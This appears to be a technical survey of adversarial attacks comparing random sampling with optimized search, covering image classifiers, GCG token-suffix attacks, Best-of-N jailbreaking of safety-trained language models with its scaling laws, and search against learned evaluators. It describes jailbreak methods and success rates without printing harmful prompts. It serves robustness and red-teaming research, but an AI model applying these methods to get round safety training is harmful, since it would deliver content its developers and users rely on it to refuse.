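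Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from a single 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

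A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust. A claim of robustness covers every possible attack, so one attack that works is enough to refute it.

Athalye and colleagues list several expectations that a tester can check. An iterated attack should do at least as well as a single step, and allowing larger changes should not make an attack less successful. With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed every time, since it could replace the picture entirely. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who can only send queries. If any of these fails, the attack has probably got stuck.

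Attacks that don't use gradients are especially useful for this check, because a defence cannot stop them just by hiding the gradient. For example, Square Attack and the Boundary Attack found adversarial inputs for networks on which gradient attacks had failed or done much worse.

Random sampling can also reveal a faulty gradient attack, even though we learn little about a network from its passing a noise test. Sampling is a poor way to find adversarial inputs, so if it finds some that a gradient attack missed, the attack is probably broken.

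A second gradient attack with a different objective can also show that a network is less robust than the first attack suggested. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the worst of several random perturbations. It had 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but 0% under 20 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimizes a different measure of error. The network probably seemed robust to PGD only because PGD failed to find the perturbations that fool it.

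Noisy scores or random answers can misdirect gradient-free attacks. A convincing test is therefore adaptive, meaning that the attacker studies the defence and designs the search to overcome it. This also applies to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive search defeated 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

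## Optimized token strings compared with random ones in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. An attacker can brighten a pixel by a hundredth of its range, but can change a token only by replacing it with a different one.

### Why a gradient only ranks the possible swaps

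A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a token, so an attacker who followed the gradient in small steps, as PGD does, would soon reach a point that no text can produce.

The gradient can still help the attacker choose between swaps. Write the token at position $i$ as a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the token in use has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Let $g_{i,v}$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for token $v$. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is

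$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}.$$

Suppose the slope is 0.5 for the current token, −1.2 for a first alternative and 0.1 for a second. The predicted changes in loss are −1.7 and −0.4, so the first alternative looks better. But the prediction assumes that the slopes stay the same throughout the swap, and a swap is a large jump. Either swap might raise the loss, so the attacker has to run the model on the new text to find out.

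Attackers also get less control from swapping tokens than from making continuous changes to a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) compared the two and found that each input token the attacker chose controlled much less than one token of output, which was not true of the activation attacks. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) train text classifiers against PGD attacks on activations because searching over activations is easier than searching over tokens.

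### Greedy coordinate gradient

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard method for optimizing a suffix, in 2023. The attacker first picks a target string $t_1, \dots, t_m$ that the model should output. For an input $x$ that includes the suffix, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each target token after the ones before it. The attack then works as follows:

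1. Start from any suffix of the chosen length.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the slopes for every vocabulary token at every suffix position.
3. At each position, make a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
4. Create $B$ candidates. Each one copies the current suffix, picks a position at random and swaps in a random token from that position's shortlist.
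5. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
6. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The loss measures progress long before the output changes. If a suffix raises the probability of a one-token target from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will almost certainly still give its old answer, but the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9.

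GCG therefore has both of the advantages that attacks have over noise, because the shortlist gives a rough direction and each step builds on the last. However, its acceptance rule is looser than Square Attack's. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an update rule for this family of attacks in which the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher.

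For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 2.56 million ways to swap one token. Shortlists of $k = 256$ tokens per position reduce these to 5,120, and a step with $B = 512$ tests about a tenth of them. A hundred such steps take 51,200 candidate evaluations, which is 2% of the number needed to test every single-token swap of one suffix.

### Getting a model to answer from a passage

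Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used GCG on a harmless task, making a model answer from a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In one example, a passage states that the BBC developed macOS. When asked who developed macOS, the model rejects the passage and answers "Apple". The researchers searched for a 20-token suffix to the passage that would make the model answer "BBC".

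The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. One set of passages was written to assert a false claim throughout. The other was real web text from a source that had replaced one name at its first mention. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it resisted the passage, so without a suffix the model never gave the passage's answer. Before this filtering, the written passages alone had changed the answers to 42% to 54% of the questions.

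Each search started from the letter x repeated 20 times and ran for 100 steps with the settings above. The target was the passage's answer followed by a full stop and the marker that ends the model's turn. As controls, the researchers tried the starting string itself and a suffix of 20 random tokens. They also tried written instructions to follow the document, and reported the wording that scored best for each model, which they chose after seeing the scores.

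The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model switched to the passage's answer.

| Text added to the passage | Llama, written passages | Mistral, written | Gemma, written | Llama, web text | Mistral, web text | Gemma, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting string | 8.9% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 9.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| Random suffix | 29.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 14.0% |
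| Best instruction | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Number of questions | 248 | 254 | 180 | 152 | 56 | 129 |

The optimized suffixes contain no readable instruction, yet they did better than the best instruction in five of the six columns. Random tokens flipped three times as many answers as the starting string did on Llama with the written passages, but they did no better than a row of x's on Gemma with web text.

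The search mostly found suffixes that make a model answer from the passage rather than ones that encode the planted answer, although the loss rewarded only that answer. Ho and colleagues tested this by changing the passage while keeping the suffix. When they deleted the passage, the models gave the planted answer at most 5% of the time. When they replaced the planted answer with another name of the same type, Llama gave the new name 90.3% of the time, Mistral 73.6% and Gemma 59.4%, compared with 2.8% to 7.9% without the suffix.

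### One suffix for many passages

Language models also have universal suffixes, the counterpart of universal perturbations for images. For each model, Ho and colleagues searched for one suffix that lowered the average loss over 20 passages, using 500 steps with 256 candidates each. When they added it to passages not used in the search, it flipped the answers to 96.9% of 131 questions on Llama, 85.9% of 149 on Mistral and 90.8% of 65 on Gemma.

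The loss was a poor predictor of how well a universal suffix worked. The search on Gemma levelled off at a loss of 1.64, compared with 0.012 for Llama, but its suffix still worked on nine in ten new passages. On Mistral, a search with a slightly different target reached a lower loss than the reported search (0.016 against 0.126), but its suffix flipped fewer answers.

A universal suffix can also have side effects. The researchers tested each model's suffix on 26 true passages. Llama and Mistral still answered correctly every time, but Gemma responded to ten of the passages with fragments of the suffix instead of an answer.

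### When a low loss isn't enough

Individual suffixes can also reach a low loss and still fail. In one case, a passage named Zora Neale Hurston as the main character of *Their Eyes Were Watching God*, a novel she wrote. The search on Llama reached a loss of 0.008, which means the model gave each target token a probability of about 99% on average. But Llama's answer named the real main character and explicitly rejected the passage's claim.

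Ho and colleagues explain that the target fixes only the start of the answer, so the model can go on to contradict it. This explanation fits seven other failures, in which Llama gave the passage's answer and then withdrew it. It fits this one less well, because Llama never gave the target answer, even though the models always output their most probable next token. The tested input may instead have differed slightly from the optimized one, since GCG works on tokens, and converting a suffix to text and back can produce different tokens.

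Even a suffix that works may affect only the output that the loss measures. When the researchers asked the same question again without repeating the passage, Llama kept to the planted answer in only 17.4% of the cases where it had first given it, Gemma in 32.4%, and Mistral in 87.9%.

Further search on the first answer did little to fix this. The researchers took 48 questions on which Llama had changed its answer and ran 150 more search steps with each of two losses. The planted answer survived the second question 14.6% of the time when the loss still covered only the first answer, and 95.8% of the time when the loss covered both answers. Because the number of steps was the same, the difference came from the loss.

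### One random suffix against 51,200 candidates

With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are $128{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{102}$, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG found a successful one for nearly every written passage after testing 51,200 candidates. This doesn't show that random search would fail, because the size of the space doesn't determine how common successful suffixes are. If 29% of all suffixes flip Llama's answer to an average question, more than $10^{101}$ of them do.

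The comparison in the table also uses unequal budgets. The random control gets one try per question, while the optimized suffix comes from 51,200 evaluations. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a similar control, with a single random suffix per prompt and no search. Such controls show that adding an arbitrary string of the same length doesn't explain the attack's success, but they don't measure how well the best of 51,200 random strings would do.

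The answer depends on how the 29% is spread across questions. If each random suffix had an independent 29% chance of flipping Llama's answer to any question, ten tries per question would flip about 97% of the answers. On Mistral and Gemma, where the rate was about 6%, 50 tries would flip about 95%. GCG would then have almost no advantage in final success rate.

At the other extreme, almost any odd text after the passage might flip some questions, while no random suffix would flip the rest. Llama's rate would then stay at about 29% even after 51,200 tries. The single-try results fit both extremes and everything between them. Trying a second random suffix on each question would narrow this down, since the total would rise to about 50% in the first case and stay at 29% in the second.

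With 51,200 tries, random sampling has at least an even chance of success on any question for which one suffix in 74,000 works. GCG therefore has a clear advantage at that budget only if successful suffixes are quite rare. The flat-boundary formula doesn't apply to tokens, so it can't be used to estimate how rare they are. Repeated sampling does succeed against language models in some settings, so it may also work here.

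### Equal numbers of tries

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on text classifiers. They adapted models from Pythia, an open family trained on the same data in the same order at every size, to tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether an IMDB film review is positive. The random and optimized attacks could each add ten tokens to the text. The random attack drew ten new tokens on each attempt, without using the results of earlier attempts, and stopped at the first success.

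In the first version of the study, GCG ran for 10 steps with 128 candidates per step, or 1,280 forward passes, and the random attack could try up to 1,280 fresh suffixes. GCG also needs a gradient at each step, which takes a forward and a backward pass. The researchers estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the ten gradients add the equivalent of about 30 forward passes. This leaves the two attacks with nearly equal computation budgets.

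GCG clearly did better than the random attack. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a summary of early results from the same group, FAR.AI, describes the random attack as significantly weaker. This is stronger evidence that GCG has an advantage than the passage experiment, because 1,280 random tries would usually find any error caused by at least one suffix in 1,850. The tasks differ, however, so this result doesn't show how large the gap would be for Ho and colleagues' passages.

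Training on random suffixes gave limited protection against optimized ones, much as training on noise did for images. In a later version of the study, it reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. The early summary had reported that protection carried over only in larger models, so the effect of model size is unsettled. Random suffixes did not fully prepare the models for GCG in either version.

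When attacks replace words with synonyms, the ranking of random sampling and search can change with the number of times the attack runs the model. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) plots attack success against this number for film reviews and for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Random sampling did fairly well at first because it tried texts far from the original. After a few hundred runs, it had fallen behind a best-first search, which keeps a list of altered texts and continues from the most promising one.

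A simple greedy search did badly in the same experiment, although it built on its earlier results. Each text had so many possible one-word changes that testing them used up the budget before the search made much progress. Keeping partial gains helps only if the attacker can find them within the budget, and GCG's shortlists address this problem.

Howe and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two advantages, because the random attack neither uses a gradient nor builds on earlier tries. A third attack that swapped random tokens and kept the best result would show how much the gradient adds. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) tested the effect of selection instead. When it replaced the greedy choice of tokens in a related optimizer with a random choice, the optimizer's rate of exact matches to the target fell from 100% to zero.

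### Success, computation and model size

Howe and colleagues also measured how GCG's success grows with the attacker's computation. Let $\rho$ be the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent. They fitted curves of the form

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^b\,\kappa^a,$$

so that the odds of success grow as a power of the computation. If $a$ were 0.5, for example, an attacker with a 10% success rate would have to spend four times as much to double the odds, which would raise the rate to about 18%. The measured success rates rose smoothly with computation for every model size, with no point at which further search stopped helping.

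Larger models tended to be harder to attack, but not consistently. On film reviews, the same number of GCG steps fooled the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) almost 100% of the time and the largest (11.6 billion) less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. In the early results, the random seed or the choice of training checkpoint could matter more than doubling the model's size.

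The researchers ran similar tests on Qwen2.5, another open model family, using models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Fooling the larger models took about as many steps as fooling the smaller ones. Attacking a larger model still takes more compute, because each step has to run that model.

Adversarial training protected models better than increasing their size alone. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But an attacker can compensate by searching longer, and when adversarial training computation doubled for a model of a given size, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate.

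### Many short searches or one long one

GCG follows only one suffix at a time, so an early choice can lead it away from better suffixes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether spreading the same number of steps over several searches works better. They used universal suffixes meant to make a model comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. They compared an ordinary 500-step GCG search with ten 30-step searches followed by 50 more steps on each of the four most promising results, which also totals 500 steps.

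The single long search produced suffixes that worked 43.7% of the time on the model used for the search, and the broader search raised this to 78.7%. On seven other models, the average success rate rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, with gains ranging from 1 to 37 percentage points.

Breadth accounted for only part of the improvement. The researchers also changed how they picked suffixes, giving extra weight to the requests on which a suffix did worst. When they used this rule only to pick the four searches to continue, and chose the final suffix by average loss, the success rate on the original model was 55.0%. When they used it only to choose the final suffix, the rate was 65.2%. Selecting by average loss can evidently discard good suffixes that the search has already found.

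This method is closer to multilevel splitting than to independent sampling. It explores several regions, as random sampling does, but each short search builds on its own partial gains for 30 steps. Most of the computation in the second stage then goes to suffixes that have already done well.

AI agents now design better optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and tested variants of suffix search on the harmless task of making a model output ten random tokens. It reached a tenth of the loss of the best tuned earlier method, mostly by recombining parts of existing methods.

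## When repeated random sampling succeeds

If each independent draw succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about $0.69/p$ draws. When one draw in 10,000 works, that is about 6,900 draws, or 7 seconds at 1,000 queries per second. The chance calculated earlier for noise on a photograph was $10^{-329}$, and no computer could make enough draws for that.

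Repeated sampling is practical when the chance of success per draw is small, but not when it is exponentially small in the number of dimensions over which the draws spread. The flat-boundary formula can give either probability, depending on that number. Noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it once in 10,000 draws in about 1,380 dimensions. A photograph has about 109 times as many dimensions, and the chance shrinks exponentially with the dimension. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by choosing draws that spread over very few dimensions.

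### Rotations and shifts

Three numbers describe a rotation combined with a horizontal and a vertical shift, however many pixels the picture has. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. They compared taking 200 gradient steps on the three numbers with trying ten random settings and with trying a grid of 775 settings. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack, counting a picture as correct only if the attack failed on it.

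| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random draw, and ten draws did much better. Plots of the loss against the angle and the shift showed many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. The MNIST plots also showed large flat regions with no slope to follow.

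A gradient is also less useful in three dimensions, because a random step typically has a component along the gradient of about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its length, compared with 1/388 for a photograph's pixel values. A grid is feasible only with a few parameters. Even two settings for each value in a photograph would give about $10^{45{,}313}$ pictures to test.

Pictures differ widely in how easily a random setting fools the network. On CIFAR-10, a single random setting fooled the network on about a third of the pictures it otherwise got right, and at least one of ten settings fooled it on about 78%. If every picture had the same one-third chance, ten settings would have fooled it on more than 98%.

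Random draws can also replace the gradient attack in adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten settings for each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack from 31.4% to 52.8%, while training on one random setting per picture raised it only to 32.9%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most errors of this kind and reports little further improvement from training with more than ten draws per picture.

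### Patterned noise

Noise on pixel values can also succeed often if the values don't vary independently. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise, which graphics programs use to generate textures. Perlin noise blends random slopes smoothly across a grid, and Gabor noise adds many small striped patches. Four parameters control how each looks.

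The researchers chose these parameters at random, without using any information from the networks. They tested 1,000 Perlin patterns, 1,000 Gabor patterns and 10,000 patterns of independent noise on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. No pattern changed a pixel value by more than 16 steps out of 255.

Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered pictures. A typical pattern of independent noise raised the error rate to 27.0%, and the most effective of the 10,000 patterns raised it only to 27.9%. The median error rate was 49.1% with Gabor noise and 57.7% with Perlin noise, and the most effective Perlin pattern produced an error rate of 73.2%. A random Perlin pattern is therefore often a universal perturbation.

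The next table gives the percentage of pictures that each network misclassified under at least one pattern. The figures include pictures that it got wrong without any noise.

| Noise | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 25.9% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Independent | 57.1% | 55.7% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
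| Gabor | 97.7% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin | 98.3% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 79.4% |

The procedural patterns did far better with a tenth as many draws. Independent noise also fooled the networks on many pictures, probably because the perturbation budget is large. On a picture 224 pixels wide, changing every value by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length 24.

Co and colleagues suggest that the patterns work because they resemble the simple features, such as stripes and blobs of colour, that the early layers of image networks detect. Independent noise has little effect on detectors of such features because the changes to neighbouring pixels mostly cancel. The same reasoning explains why random vectors from the 100-dimensional subspace found by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did better than ordinary noise. Finding that subspace required a network, whereas a short formula is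 enough to generate Perlin noise.

Gabor patterns with wider stripes fooled all five networks more often, but Perlin patterns with thinner bands did better on the four ordinary networks, so low frequency is not the whole explanation. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports even better results with two other texture formulas, Simplex and Worley noise.

With only four parameters, an attacker can also search efficiently. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. It needed about a fifth as many queries as choosing settings at random, and averaged fewer than ten queries per successful attack. But the attacker has little control over which wrong label the network gives, and the search can find only perturbations that the formula can produce.

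### Many versions of one request

Repeated sampling also works on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 such requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They sent each model up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each request and stopped at the first harmful answer. They generated each version independently, so earlier failures didn't guide later attempts.

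The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. A single unaltered request succeeded only 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 versions raised this to 41%. The success rate for most models roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of versions per request, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. The right-hand side is a power law, which means that multiplying $N$ by a given factor always divides it by the same amount. The two Claude figures for 100 and 10,000 versions give $b \approx 0.28$. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the failure rate, so halving the failures takes about 12 times as many versions.

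This decline is much slower than the formula for repeated draws suggests. If each version of a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ versions fail is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls exponentially with $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each individual request did follow an exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because $p$ varies so much between them.

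Suppose half of all requests have a success chance below 1 in 10 per version, a quarter below 1 in 100, an eighth below 1 in 1,000, and so on. After $N$ versions, the requests on which the attacker has still failed are roughly those with a success chance below $1/N$. That is about half the requests after 10 versions, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $N$ halves the failures, which is a power law with $b \approx 0.3$, even though the chance of failure on each individual request falls exponentially with $N$.

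Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of success chances near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Their theory also explains an exception in the data, Llama 3 8B, for which failures fell faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the average's decline.

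The spread in success chances across requests also affects how to forecast risk from a small test. If none of 100 versions of a request works, the plug-in method, which treats the observed success rate as the true one, predicts that no version ever will. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success chances of all the requests together. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first attempt can overtake another after about 15 attempts.

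### Whether the curve is a true power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argued that best-of-N success doesn't follow a fixed power law. In tests with up to 10,000 versions per request, the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 as the number of versions, $N$, grew from 2 to a few hundred. This rise fits a model in which the logarithm of the success chance follows a bell curve across requests, because such a curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires.

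Biroli used data from up to 100 versions to predict failure rates at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method, which implies a fixed exponent at large $N$, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

Most of these experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the request instead of varying the text, and the models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The automatic judge was also unreliable. In a human audit of one model's answers, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were really harmful. With a stricter judge, 79% of the flagged answers were really harmful, but the exponent still drifted and Biroli's predictions were still more accurate than the alternatives.

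The earlier studies give some support to a rising exponent. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 versions and consistently underestimated the final success rate for the models that were easiest to attack. In 12 comparisons by Feng and colleagues, the forecast was too low in nine, too high in two and exact in one. An exponent that rises with $N$ would cause underestimates like these. A fixed power law is therefore probably an approximation that is useful over a limited range but tends to underestimate the success rate for a large number of attempts.

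A related disagreement concerns curves that become exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found roughly a power law when they sampled a model's answers to unaltered requests. After they added an optimized suffix, the failure rate for some weaker models fell as

$$C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. Their explanation is that a power law needs some requests with success chances arbitrarily close to zero. If a strong suffix raises even the hardest request's chance above some minimum, the failures must eventually fall exponentially.

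Biroli offers another explanation. Every finite test set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the others, the average follows that request's exponential curve. In support of this, averages over smaller random subsets of the requests became exponential at smaller $N$. However, Biroli's model does not cover optimized suffixes, so this result doesn't rule out the effect that Halder and colleagues describe. Repeating the subset test with an optimized suffix would help distinguish the two explanations, because a true minimum chance of success would keep the change to an exponential at about the same $N$ however many requests the test included.

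### Sampling inputs and sampling outputs

An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, so an attacker who wants a different answer has to change the input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so an attacker can sample outputs as well as inputs.

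Drawing many outputs from one version of a request can have very different results from drawing one output from each of many versions. Suppose one version in 100 gets a harmful answer half the time, and the others never do. If the attacker picks a version at random and draws 100 outputs from it, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 1%. If the attacker draws one output from each of 100 random versions, the chance is about 39%.

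Random variation in both the prompt and the model's output mattered in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. On the three text models they highlight, with 500 attempts per request, varying the prompt succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original. But resending a variant that had already worked produced another harmful answer only about 30% of the time, so many of the successes also depended on chance in the model's output.

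In Biroli's model, drawing another output from the same version is at first about as useful as trying another version, but the returns diminish after roughly 2 to 15 outputs per version, depending on the model being attacked.

### Optimizing the prompt or drawing more outputs

Optimized attacks such as GCG traditionally use almost all their computation to improve the prompt, then test it with a single output. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) asked whether using some of that computation to draw more outputs would work better. They tested five attacks on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests.

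One optimization step took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 outputs of 256 tokens each, depending on the attack. For GCG, it was 92 outputs. Shifting effort from optimization to output sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at equal computation, or reached the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation.

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling one output after 250 GCG steps produced a harmful response to 37% of the requests. Sampling 50 outputs after only five steps succeeded on 46%, with about a forty-fifth of the computation. Those five steps may have contributed nothing, because sampling 50 outputs with no suffix also succeeded on 46%.

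Longer optimization helped when the attacker also drew several outputs. After 250 steps, sampling 50 outputs succeeded on 79% of the requests, compared with 65% for 1,000 outputs without a suffix. But 250 steps took as much computation as generating about 23,000 outputs. If the success rate without a suffix continued along the power law fitted to the results for 50 and 1,000 outputs, it would also reach about 79% at 23,000. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that GCG's advantage over plain sampling on this model may be small at equal computation.

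The best way to divide effort between optimization and sampling depends on how rarely the model gives a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained further to resume refusing after it has begun to comply. Sampling fifty outputs per request produced a harmful answer for only 4% of the requests after five GCG steps, but for 52% after 250. On this model, optimization made harmful outputs likely enough for sampling to become useful.

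Among the five attacks, only GCG consistently found better prompts as it ran, along with, to a lesser extent, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the prompt. GCG mostly reduced refusals, without making the remaining answers more harmful. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran also compared attacks by how much computation they used in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), and found prompt-based methods more efficient than optimization.

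Testing with a single output can also give the wrong impression of which model is safer. After 250 GCG steps, sampling one output per request produced a harmful response for 20% of requests on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 outputs per request, the order reversed, with success rates of 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

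## Experiments on search against learned evaluators

The attacks described so far succeed when a model gives a wrong label or a forbidden answer. A search can also look for whatever a learned evaluator scores highest. The evaluator is a trained model whose score is used as a proxy for quality, so a high score may mean that the output is good or that the evaluator is wrong.

To distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the evaluator, an experiment must track both the optimized score and an independent measure of quality throughout the search. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats a rising score with falling quality as a sign of over-optimization, and notes that an exploit can also raise the score while quality stays the same. Evaluator errors are harmful when they favour some outputs over others, whereas adding the same constant to every score leaves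 the ranking unchanged.

The independent measure is usually another model, because human judgements are expensive. If that model makes the same errors as the evaluator, the experiment will underestimate how much search exploits those errors.

### Choosing the noise behind an image

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. With the usual settings, the starting noise determines the final image, so a searcher can get a better image by finding better noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared three searches:

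- **Random search** draws independent starting noises, generates an image from each and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling.
- **Local search** tries noises a fixed distance from the current one, moves to the best of them and repeats.
- **Path search** adds fresh noise to partly finished images, removes it again and continues from the versions that score best.

The searches used only the scores from an evaluator, which the researchers call a verifier. One verifier predicts how attractive people will find an image, based on the image alone. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts people's overall preference. A fourth verifier averages the rankings of the other three. As an independent measure, a language model graded the final images from 0 to 100.

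The researchers used 200 prompts and gave every search the same limit of 2,880 passes through the image model per prompt, enough for random search to generate 96 images. Images made without any search had an average grade of 84.29.

| Optimized score | No search | Random | Local | Path | Grade, random | Grade, local | Grade, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 5.79 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 6.31 | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
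| CLIPScore | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Average ranking | – | – | – | – | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Random search raised every verifier's score the most and also earned the highest grades. Judged by those grades, raising the scores did not reduce quality.

Other measures did show overfitting. Searching for attractive images lowered CLIPScore slightly, and searching for a high CLIPScore made images less attractive. A second set of prompts tests whether an image has the requested colours, shapes and textures. On these prompts, random search for attractiveness lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while searching with ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

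The clearest damage was a loss of variety when Ma and colleagues ran random search on ImageNet classes with a classifier as the verifier. Individual images kept improving, but the collection's FID, which measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, eventually got worse.

Random search can pick noise from anywhere, so for every image it tends to end up in the regions the verifier scores highest. Local search stays near its random starting point, and different starting points lead to different images, so it lost less variety. But when the researchers made its steps larger, FID began to worsen after about 1,000 passes. The distance the search could cover seems to have mattered more than whether each trial built on the last.

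Sequential search therefore does not always exploit a learned evaluator better than independent sampling. It can accumulate small gains, as Square Attack did, but a budget of 96 images allows only a few dozen small moves. Independent draws sample from the whole noise space from the start.

Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, also found that random search beat local search, with an even smaller budget of 12 infrared street scenes per search. Random search raised the verifier's score from 0.012 to 0.060, while local search raised it to 0.042. Random search also had the best FID (lower is better), at 66.7 compared with 69.2 for local search and 74.6 for no search.

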